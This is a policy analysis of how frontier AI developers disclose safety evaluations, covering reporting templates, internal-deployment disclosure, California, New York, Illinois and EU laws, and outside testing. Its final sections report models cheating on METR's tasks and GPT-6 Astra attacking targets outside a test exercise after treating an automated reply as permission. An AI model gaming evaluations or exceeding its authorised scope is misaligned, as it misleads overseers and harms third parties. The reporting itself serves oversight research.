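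A developer may have good reasons not to publish a sample question about weapons or a full account of how it defeated its own safeguards. In such cases, McCaslin and colleagues recommend redacting only the dangerous parts. Their example is a question about modifying a pathogen. It omits the pathogen's name and every laboratory step, but readers can still see what kinds of answer the task requires and that the missing protocol is about 600 words long, which gives them some idea of the task's difficulty.

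If even that would reveal too much, the developer can give the details to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and include that party's statement in the report. The developer then gets full credit for the criterion. This arrangement can also protect trade secrets. The idea of giving the public one version and trusted groups another predates STREAM. NTIA recommended something similar in 2024.

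Tiered access of this kind is better than an unexplained gap, but its value depends on what the independent party did. A statement that an institute's experts examined the elicitation methods and found them adequate is much more useful than a statement that the institute received a description of them, which is of little use. The institute also has to be free to publish its reservations.

Developers under pressure to launch could object that so much reporting would take too long. McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit the work to writing down what a careful tester would already know, and they supply a three-page template. Many entries need only a few sentences. But some of the most useful information is expensive to collect. In their example of a human baseline study, 15 experts work for up to eight hours each at $200 an hour, so a single test could cost up to $24,000 before bonuses. That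 is a small sum for OpenAI or Google but could matter to a university or a small company. STREAM therefore lets developers skip the human baseline if they explain why and offer another comparison, such as the score of a more capable model.

### Evaluation Cards

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe a public database they built to gather results that developers and others have already published and to flag missing information. Developers would not have to fill in a new form. The team based the design on 52 papers and interviews with 12 specialists. By June 2026, the database held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models.

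The database shows whether a result includes the settings needed to repeat it, how much documentation exists for the benchmark, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. It also traces each score to a specific part of a benchmark. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced questions in the MATH-500 version, as reported by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

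When a developer reports no result for a test, the EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the database, leaves the entry blank. It treats a missing entry as "a claim not made" and does not estimate a score. Readers can therefore see that a developer published no result for a test that its competitors reported, but they can't tell whether the developer never ran the test or ran it and disliked the result. A link to a plan published before testing would help them tell. The database has a field for this link, but Reuel and colleagues found it filled in for 0.0% of benchmarks.

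Matching a result to the right model is also difficult. The database can match different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", which helps to collect results in one place. But customers can't learn from a name whether the developer tested the released model or an earlier version. STREAM is stricter and requires developers to state whether the tested and released versions were identical and, if they tested only another version, to estimate how its capabilities differ from those of the released model.

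Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Most omitted the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, or the maximum length of an answer. When both a developer and an outsider had reported a model's result on the same benchmark, outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied 0.0%. The developers' figure may partly reflect how the database imports their results, since some companies put such details in footnotes.

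The median benchmark had only three of the 28 documentation fields (10.7%) filled in. But the database had a matching description for just 211 of its 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark probably lacks one. The low figure could therefore be due to how the project collects information as much as to poor documentation by the benchmark's creators.

The evidence for outside testing is stronger. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Scores from several organisations could be compared on the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of these they differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. A buyer who relies on a single published score therefore has reason to ask how someone else would have run the test.

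Reuel and colleagues deliberately give no grades, which lowers the incentive to fill in fields just to move up a ranking but may also let companies ignore gaps in their documentation. A developer instead sees a badge with the share of its results that are fully documented, and the EvalEval Coalition advises it to treat a low number as "a backlog, not a verdict". Planned integration with Hugging Face would make developers more likely to see the gaps. Because the project draws on published results, it can cover developers that have never agreed to take part.

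### Models at work inside the company

System cards usually appear when a company releases a model, but by then its staff may have been using the model for months. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) ask in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* what a company should report about such use. They focus on models that do privileged work, such as writing training code, producing training data or testing other models, including models that customers can also use. A fault in this work could carry over into the next model.

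| Category | Examples of what the developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How the models relate to public ones, their scores on tests of AI research, and their share of the computing power used to run models internally |
| Usage | The tasks they do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors them, whether it has tried to make them fool the monitors, and how they score on tests for misaligned behaviour |
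| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and what the company will do if it sees worrying behaviour |

Some of this is commercially sensitive. Disclosing a sharp rise in the computing power devoted to internal models might reveal a company's research strategy and lead competitors to automate their own research faster. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the exact figures to regulators or to outsiders bound by a confidentiality agreement. A company could also wait briefly before revealing which family an internal model belongs to. Confidential access has some precedent, since Anthropic shared internal documents with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, for a review of the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models.

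To limit the cost, companies would repeat the benchmark tests after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Charnock and colleagues recommend two benchmarks, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which may already be too easy for the most capable models. Once every strong model scores near the maximum, the benchmarks can no longer measure much progress. A template that names particular tests will therefore need frequent revision. STREAM avoids this problem by covering how to describe any test, but that leaves developers free to pick an easy one.

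Companies may also fear embarrassment. If a developer admits that its models work for days with little supervision, a regulator may object even if the public never sees the report. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality can't remove this risk, but argue that the company benefits from learning about a problem before it causes an incident. This is their least convincing reply, because the company would face the regulator's objections immediately, while the incident might never happen.

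No company appears to have adopted the full list, though some of the information is already public. Anthropic has disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI has disclosed that its researchers used Codex to debug the training of new Codex models. Both disclosures make the products look good, but outsiders would learn more about the danger from the number of changes to the training process that no human checked. Rules in California and the European Union already require some reporting on internal use, but Charnock and colleagues say the rules do not specify what the reports should contain.

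### Faults found after release

A system card can also go out of date when users find faults that the developer missed. Sidhpurwala and colleagues at the software company Red Hat propose a "hazard-aware" system card that the developer updates after each discovery. It would describe the whole product, including parts outside the model such as filters and databases. It would also list each known hazard with its likelihood, the developer's response and the version that contains the fix.

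Every hazard would get a number, as security flaws in ordinary software do. In an invented example, users of a health chatbot discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The developer records the hazard as ASH-2025-0142, adjusts a filter and the chatbot's standing instructions, and publishes version 1.3 of the card with a note of both changes. A hospital using the chatbot could then check whether its version included the fix.

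Both people and software could read the card, so a customer could automatically block any product with an unresolved hazard. Sidhpurwala and colleagues also expect automation to address the complaint that updating cards takes too much work. Software can fill in version numbers and dates, but a person still has to judge whether a fix works.

Supporters of the proposed standards respond to the worry that disclosure would help attackers by pointing to open-source software, where publishing code led people to find and fix flaws faster. Developers would describe a hazard publicly in general terms and share the exact prompts only with trusted parties. The comparison to software is useful but imperfect, because a software update often closes a flaw completely, while a chatbot that can no longer be tricked by questions about celebrities may still be tricked by similar questions about athletes.

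Without a central body to assign hazard numbers, each developer would assign its own. Sidhpurwala and colleagues acknowledge that this could produce overlapping numbers and confusion. Self-assignment would also let a company keep its list short by searching less thoroughly for hazards. No major developer appears to use such numbers. OpenAI's change log for the Astra card is a partial equivalent, but it mostly records changes to the document itself.

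Updating a model card does less good for an open-weight model, because the developer can't change copies people have already downloaded. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate safety card for these models. The developer would name the earlier models that shaped the new one, such as those that generated its training data, and explain where its safety training came from. Someone building on the model could then check whether it had inherited a known weakness.

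They also examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75.2% of the 500 had some safety-specific content. But developers often wrote only a general warning, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without explaining how they had tested the model or when it failed. More popular models did not have more thorough safety documentation. The model card is by far the most widely adopted template in AI, so this is good evidence for the objection that templates encourage form-filling. Hugging Face's template makes the section on risks optional, and a developer can fill it with a sentence that would fit any model. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this in STREAM by asking narrow questions that developers can't answer with a general warning, such as how many experts graded the answers.

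### Anthropic's proposal and the G7 framework

In July 2025 Anthropic proposed that the law require transparency from the largest AI developers. To spare small companies the cost, it suggested exempting those below a certain size, for example about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or equipment. Covered companies would publish a safety framework and, when they released a model, a system card summarising their tests, results and safeguards. They could redact sensitive information, but lying about their compliance would be illegal.

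Anthropic wanted the requirements to stay general because testing methods can become outdated within months. This is a reasonable argument against writing particular benchmarks into law, but a weaker one against requiring a margin of error or a description of the model tested, which are useful for any test. Under Anthropic's proposal, the developer in the worked example could probably publish its sentence about 12 out of 40 tasks and still comply. The proposal would also have required little change from Anthropic, which already published both kinds of document. California's SB 53 later required similar documents.

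The G7 framework has a clearer record of voluntary adoption. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, launched a questionnaire for organisations to report how they apply the code. About 20 took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the OECD published their answers online.

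The questions cover matters such as how an organisation identifies risks, protects its systems and reports incidents. Asking every organisation the same questions makes the answers easier to compare. But the questions are mostly about general practices, so a company can accurately describe a thorough testing process without giving any results for the model it has just released.

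## Disclosure laws and how regulators have tested them

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have gone further than the G7 by passing laws that require developers to report on particular models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the EU has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

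An official can check whether a safety report exists, whether it is complete and whether it is true. In the earlier example, the developer reported that its model solved 12 of 40 tasks. Anyone can see whether that report was online on launch day. To judge whether it is complete, an official has to know what other tests the developer ran, including the second run that scored 50%. To judge whether it is true, the official needs the test records or the model. California's law makes a missing report easy to catch but gives officials few special tools for finding an incomplete or false one. The EU has stronger powers, which it began using in August.

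### What developers must publish

The table compares the four sets of rules. The details come from the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU's maximum fine comes from the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

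| Law | Published | Given to the authority | Timing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Safety framework, and a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model | Summaries of risk assessments on internal use, incident reports | Transparency report by release, internal-use summaries normally every three months, incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
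| RAISE Act (New York) | The same two documents | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The same two documents, plus a redacted audit report | The same as New York | The same as New York, with a yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
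| AI Act and Code of Practice (EU) | Summary of the content used for training | Technical documentation and, from signatories of the Code, a Safety and Security Model Report on each high-risk model | Each request for information sets its own deadline | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

A company can sign the voluntary Code of Practice to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, or meet them in another way. In California the public gets at least a summary of the safety findings, but in the EU the fullest account goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

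The three state laws cover "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token of text, so a model with 500 billion parameters would exceed the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

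Under a fixed computing threshold, a developer can't justify skipping a report by saying it doesn't consider a model a frontier model, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it published no system card for GPT-4.1. But outsiders rarely know how much computing power went into a model. In the Stanford index, OpenAI disclosed nothing about this for its model. A customer who finds no transparency report therefore can't tell whether the developer broke the law or the model fell below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify which developers and models they cover.

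Under SB 53, a developer must publish the transparency report before or when it deploys the model. A smaller developer's report mainly covers basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps it took to follow its framework. Developers can include this information in a system card instead of publishing a separate report.

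This deadline would have made the six-week wait for Grok 4's model card illegal, if the model was large enough for the law to cover it. Calling a release "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably wouldn't exempt it. SB 53 makes an exception when a developer shares a model primarily so that others can help develop or evaluate it, which fits a trial with outside testers much better than a public launch.

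The content requirements are weaker. A developer doesn't have to give the number of tasks, the margin of error or the elicitation methods, so the bare sentence about 12 tasks out of 40 would probably be enough. The law encourages developers to match the industry's best practices but doesn't require them to.

A developer that redacts something must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This is stricter than the Seoul commitments, which let each company decide what to withhold. But leaving a detail out of a summary doesn't count as redaction, so the developer doesn't have to explain the omission.

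The required summaries also cover only catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control. Much of a typical system card therefore remains voluntary. For example, Anthropic could leave its tests of political influence campaigns out of its next card without breaking this law.

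### What only the authorities see

Large developers must also report on models they use internally. In California, they send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any schedule other than every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through records requests.

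Charnock and colleagues fairly criticize such rules for not specifying what a report must contain, since SB 53 requires only "a summary of any assessment". A developer that assessed nothing in a quarter would have nothing to send, unless its own framework required an assessment. The rule is still useful because, without such reports, the state might not know that an unreleased model exists.

Incident reports are confidential too. Starting in 2027, California will publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information from them. New York will do the same from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. A customer reading one of these annual reports might learn roughly what happened but not whose model was involved.

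In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. It did so after its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July did not trigger the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The proposal would require developers to monitor such models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but apparently not a model that secretly sabotaged its own developer's research.

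OpenAI, which did not support SB 53 until after the governor signed it, was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law. It made the request near the end of the legislative session, and it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time. The Next Web also reports that the Trump administration has been trying to stop states from regulating AI on their own. A federal law could override SB 53.

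New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed the required statement of ownership and contacts. The lists will let customers check whether a company considers itself covered, but they won't show which of its models exceed the computing threshold.

### Fines and false statements

A $1 million fine is small for the companies these laws cover. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns that much in less than half an hour, and the EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a long breach could cost several million dollars. Even then, paying might be cheaper than delaying a valuable launch.

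New York originally set much higher penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The governor signed that version on 19 December 2025 and an amended one on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment cut both penalties by 90% and brought them closer to California's.

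The main penalties in all three state laws apply only to large developers. A smaller company with a frontier model must publish the basic report and must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but it faces no fine under SB 53 if it misleads them. Customers can't use these laws to sue over a misleading safety report. In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, and New York's law gives private parties no right to sue.

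SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The ban isn't limited to the transparency report, so it should also apply to launch posts and interviews. OpenAI's claim that Astra is the most aligned model in the world is probably too general to fall under the ban. A false claim that a model could not help anyone make a biological weapon would be a much clearer case.

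The ban doesn't apply to good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. This protects a company that tested carefully but turned out to be wrong. It could also protect one that relied on weak tests, if those were normal in the industry at the time.

Officials will often need help from inside the company to discover a false statement. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to report a violation to the attorney general. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to the company punishing them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so anyway. SB 53 would probably cover a tester who knew about the missing 50% run but not a marketing employee who knew that the launch post was misleading, though California's general whistleblower law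 might help the marketing employee.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will require regular checks by independent auditors. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes this as the first such requirement in a US state AI law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from transparency to verification.

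From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have relevant expertise, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law, as well as other materials it reasonably needs. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

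The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules, explains any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit covers the transparency report, the developer's compliance with its framework and the ban on false statements. An auditor should therefore compare published claims with internal records and could find the missing 50% run. But the law doesn't require the auditor to repeat any tests, and it mentions access to materials but not to the model. If the developer had used poor prompts, an expert auditor might notice but couldn't measure how much better the model would have done with good ones.

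The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may be lenient in order to be hired again. In Los Angeles, restaurant inspectors seem to have rounded scores up to an A even though the restaurants didn't pay them. Illinois's independence rules reduce the risk of leniency but don't remove it.

The state will let a developer follow a federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires equivalent audits. In California and New York, developers can substitute a federal standard only for the incident reporting rules.

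### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first public test about five weeks after it took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required.

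These safeguards are meant to prevent a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

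OpenAI used the phrase "in conjunction with" in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex and said it was clarifying "ambiguous" wording in the framework. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project believes OpenAI should have fixed any ambiguity before the launch. That is a strong point, because a company that interprets its own rule in the document reporting the result can choose the reading that suits the result.

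Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI needed the safeguards regardless of how autonomous the model was. OpenAI's defence depends both on its own reading being correct and on its judgement of the model's autonomy. The company said it had used "proxy evaluations", meaning tests of related abilities, and that internal experts had confirmed the result. It also admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

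The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This makes OpenAI's conclusion harder to accept but doesn't refute it, because the best model on a benchmark may still fall short of the level OpenAI had in mind.

SB 53 makes an exception for good faith when a developer makes a false statement about its risks or its compliance, but not when it fails to follow its own framework. If a court read OpenAI's framework as the Midas Project did, the company could therefore have broken the law even if it sincerely believed its own interpretation. A court might still consider that good faith when setting the fine, which depends on the severity of the violation.

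The California attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The Midas Project could publish its complaint but could not itself seek the penalty in court.

OpenAI had published both a framework and a report on the model, so a check for missing documents would have found nothing wrong. The Midas Project found the possible violation by comparing the company's promises with its account of what it had done. Requiring both documents makes this comparison possible, but an outsider has to read them closely, and the framework has to be specific enough for a contradiction to be clear.

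### The incentive to promise less

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company writes a safety plan of its choice, describes it honestly and changes it when necessary. It breaks the law only if it misleads people or doesn't follow the plan.

Fining developers for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to write vague ones. For example, one developer might promise not to release any model that solves more than 40% of a set of biological tasks without a particular safeguard, while another promises to "consider appropriate safeguards" when tests suggest higher risk. If both release a model that scores 45% without the safeguard, the first has broken its framework and faces a fine of up to $1 million. The second can say that it considered the safeguard and decided against it.

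An auditor in Illinois would have the same difficulty, since the second developer's conduct doesn't clearly break any promise it has made. SB 53 requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including how the company defines its thresholds and applies safeguards, but the company decides how specific to be.

New York's wording is slightly stronger. Its law requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each subject, while the California and Illinois laws use the word "approaches." New York's office can also write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. It could use this power to require numerical thresholds, though companies would probably argue that such a rule went beyond the statute.

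Promises to pause development are even riskier for a company to leave in its framework. A pause could cost far more than any fine, and under SB 53 breaking the promise may be illegal. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Competition already gave the companies a strong reason to avoid such promises, so the timing doesn't show that the law caused the change.

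SB 53 allows a large developer to remove a promise to pause, but the developer must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. New York and Illinois have the same rule. None of the three laws sets a standard for the justification. A company could write that its rivals had not made the same promise, and the attorney general would have no clear basis in SB 53 for rejecting that reason.

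The 30-day period also appears to let a company change its framework shortly before a launch and publish the new version afterwards. Until then, customers would compare the model with rules the company no longer followed. Requiring companies to publish changes before relying on them would close this gap with little added burden.

The duty to explain changes is still an improvement on voluntary frameworks, which a company could rewrite without telling anyone. Customers and researchers can now compare versions and judge the company's reasons for changing them. The duty helps less when a framework is vague from the start, because a company that never made a specific commitment doesn't have to explain its absence.

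### The EU AI Office's first requests

The EU's AI Office can investigate a company's claims more directly. It gained its powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The legal site Mondaq explains how these powers work.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a provider to supply documents and other information that show whether it complies. The request must state its purpose and legal basis, list the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for a false or incomplete answer. If the answer is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also ask for corrective measures under Article 93 and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

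For the model that solved 12 of 40 tasks, the AI Office could start by asking the developer for the results of every run. A developer that left out the 50% score would risk a fine for an incomplete answer. The office could then repeat the test with better prompts and, if the model proved dangerous, ask the developer to add safeguards. The three state laws don't give American officials an equivalent power to test a model.

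The Commission can also impose fines directly, whereas California's attorney general has to bring a civil action. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calculates that 3% of worldwide turnover would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. That percentage is lower than the 4% under the EU's data protection law and the 6% under its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

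The AI Office sent its first formal requests in August, almost certainly on 24 August, though sources disagree on the date. Mätzler gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and he is well placed to know because his firm represents AI providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

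In one set of requests, the Commission asked about the safety and security of models, independent outside evaluations, and how companies monitor models after release. It did not name the recipients, though Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. In the other set, the Commission asked companies how they complied with copyright rules and required summaries of their training data.

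According to Mondaq, the copyright requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published those summaries or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) instead gives more than 30 as the number of companies that received requests of any kind.

The copyright requests began with an easy check, since officials could see that a company had not published its summary. The safety requests can go further. For example, an answer about outside evaluations would let officials compare what a company told the public with what its evaluators did. The requests alone don't show that any recipient broke the law. Boursorama describes them as a step before a possible formal investigation.

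Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", but providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most dangerous general-purpose models, received extra questions about their additional duties. The title could mislead a company about whether it has to reply. According to Mondaq, a company can decline to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, such as a finished product, but ignoring a request about a general-purpose model is among the grounds for a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

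The AI Office can also learn from others what companies leave out of their reports. According to Mätzler, it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for businesses that build on another company's model, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. A well-documented complaint could give the office grounds for another request under Article 91, and an employee could tell it about a test the company had not mentioned.

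European regulators can also act under other laws when a model causes visible harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform. The case concerned xAI's Grok, and officials could start from images that users had already seen. They will have no such starting point when a danger has appeared only in a company's private tests.

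Even with full access, the AI Office may have trouble judging whether a report is good enough. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the office partly holds companies to standards they set for themselves. The Code of Practice tells companies at which stages to disclose information, but leaves them so much freedom to decide what is relevant and how to describe it that a company can comply while disclosing little.

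One of her examples comes from the Astra system card. When OpenAI tested Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task if it had not refused. In the earlier example, a model that solved 12 of 40 tasks and refused eight scored 30% with refusals counted as failures and 37.5% with them excluded. Counting them as successes would raise its score to 50%, the only one of the three scores above the 40% danger threshold.

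All three scores are accurate, so an official who checked them against the test records would find nothing false. OpenAI chose the most cautious method and disclosed it, but another company could choose a different method and report a lower risk for an identical model.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers have to make such judgements. Each company would state what it chose and why, but could choose differently from its competitors. These statements could become form-filling, as the risk sections of many model cards have. But the question of how a company treats refusals is too specific to answer with a general warning, and officials could recalculate each company's score by the same method before comparing it with a threshold.

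## Outside tests and incidents as checks on company claims

Cheating can distort a model's score as much as refusals can. In June 2026 the non-profit METR measured how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The result was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs in which Sol cheated.

METR had no product to sell, which is the main reason to value its results over a company's own. But it could test Sol only on terms that OpenAI accepted, and those terms affect how much anyone can conclude from the results.

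### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

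METR (2026) published all three estimates.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose Sol attempted ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours, and it solved three honestly, cheated on five and failed two. Its success rate would be 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success, so its time horizon would appear to be below 16 hours by the first method and above 16 hours by the second. Excluding the cheated attempts would leave three successes in five, or 60%, but would use only half the tasks. METR lost the data for several of its most informative long tasks by excluding cheated attempts, which is why the interval around 71 hours is so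 wide.

The standard method is sensible because a model that finds a hidden answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. But it may underestimate Sol, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been harder. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. Another tester, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its tests of cyber capability.

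METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so the independent assessment depended partly on the company's own results.

OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a "railfree" version, and Sol's unedited chain of thought, and answered a questionnaire about risk. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions at their request. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation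 as robust formal oversight.

Readers can be fairly confident in the unflattering parts of METR's post because OpenAI approved them for publication. It is harder to know what a less favourable evaluation would have looked like after the same approval process.

### AISI and GPT-6 Astra

AISI is a government body, so it doesn't need developers' money, but it needs their permission to test a model before release. Its results on GPT-6 Astra conflict with one of OpenAI's main safety claims.

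OpenAI claimed in its safety overview for Astra that the model was better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". AISI tested this claim with simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the exercise in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

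OpenAI had included AISI's early findings in the Astra system card but not in the overview. The card's figure was 12% when the instructions did not mention internet access. AISI was still running follow-up experiments then, so the later figure of 29.2% may come from different runs or a different way of counting. The more important omission was that the card's section on AISI's test gave no result for Sol, the model Astra replaced. A customer reading the card on launch day, 3 September, could see that Astra sometimes attacked forbidden targets but not that it did so more often than Sol. AISI published the comparison on 28 September.

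OpenAI's claim had some basis. In the company's own, narrower test, Astra never attacked the planted targets, while Sol often did. AISI's figures count completed attacks, and Astra is the more capable model, so some of the gap may come from Sol trying and failing.

Astra behaved better than Sol in one respect, often asking for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. A business that lets Astra work unattended should therefore not assume that Astra will wait for a person to answer after it asks for permission.

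AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the 29.2% measures how the model tends to behave if those filters fail, rather than what customers will see.

AISI's results mostly support OpenAI's claims about capability. OpenAI had rated Astra Critical for cyberattacks, which means that with the right tools it could attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 1 December AISI published a test on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while Sol always failed. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

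AISI listed many reasons for caution. No security staff were defending the network, one important protection was off, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had planned. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But OpenAI's rating acknowledged a danger, and AISI's test makes it unlikely that the company invented it to advertise the model.

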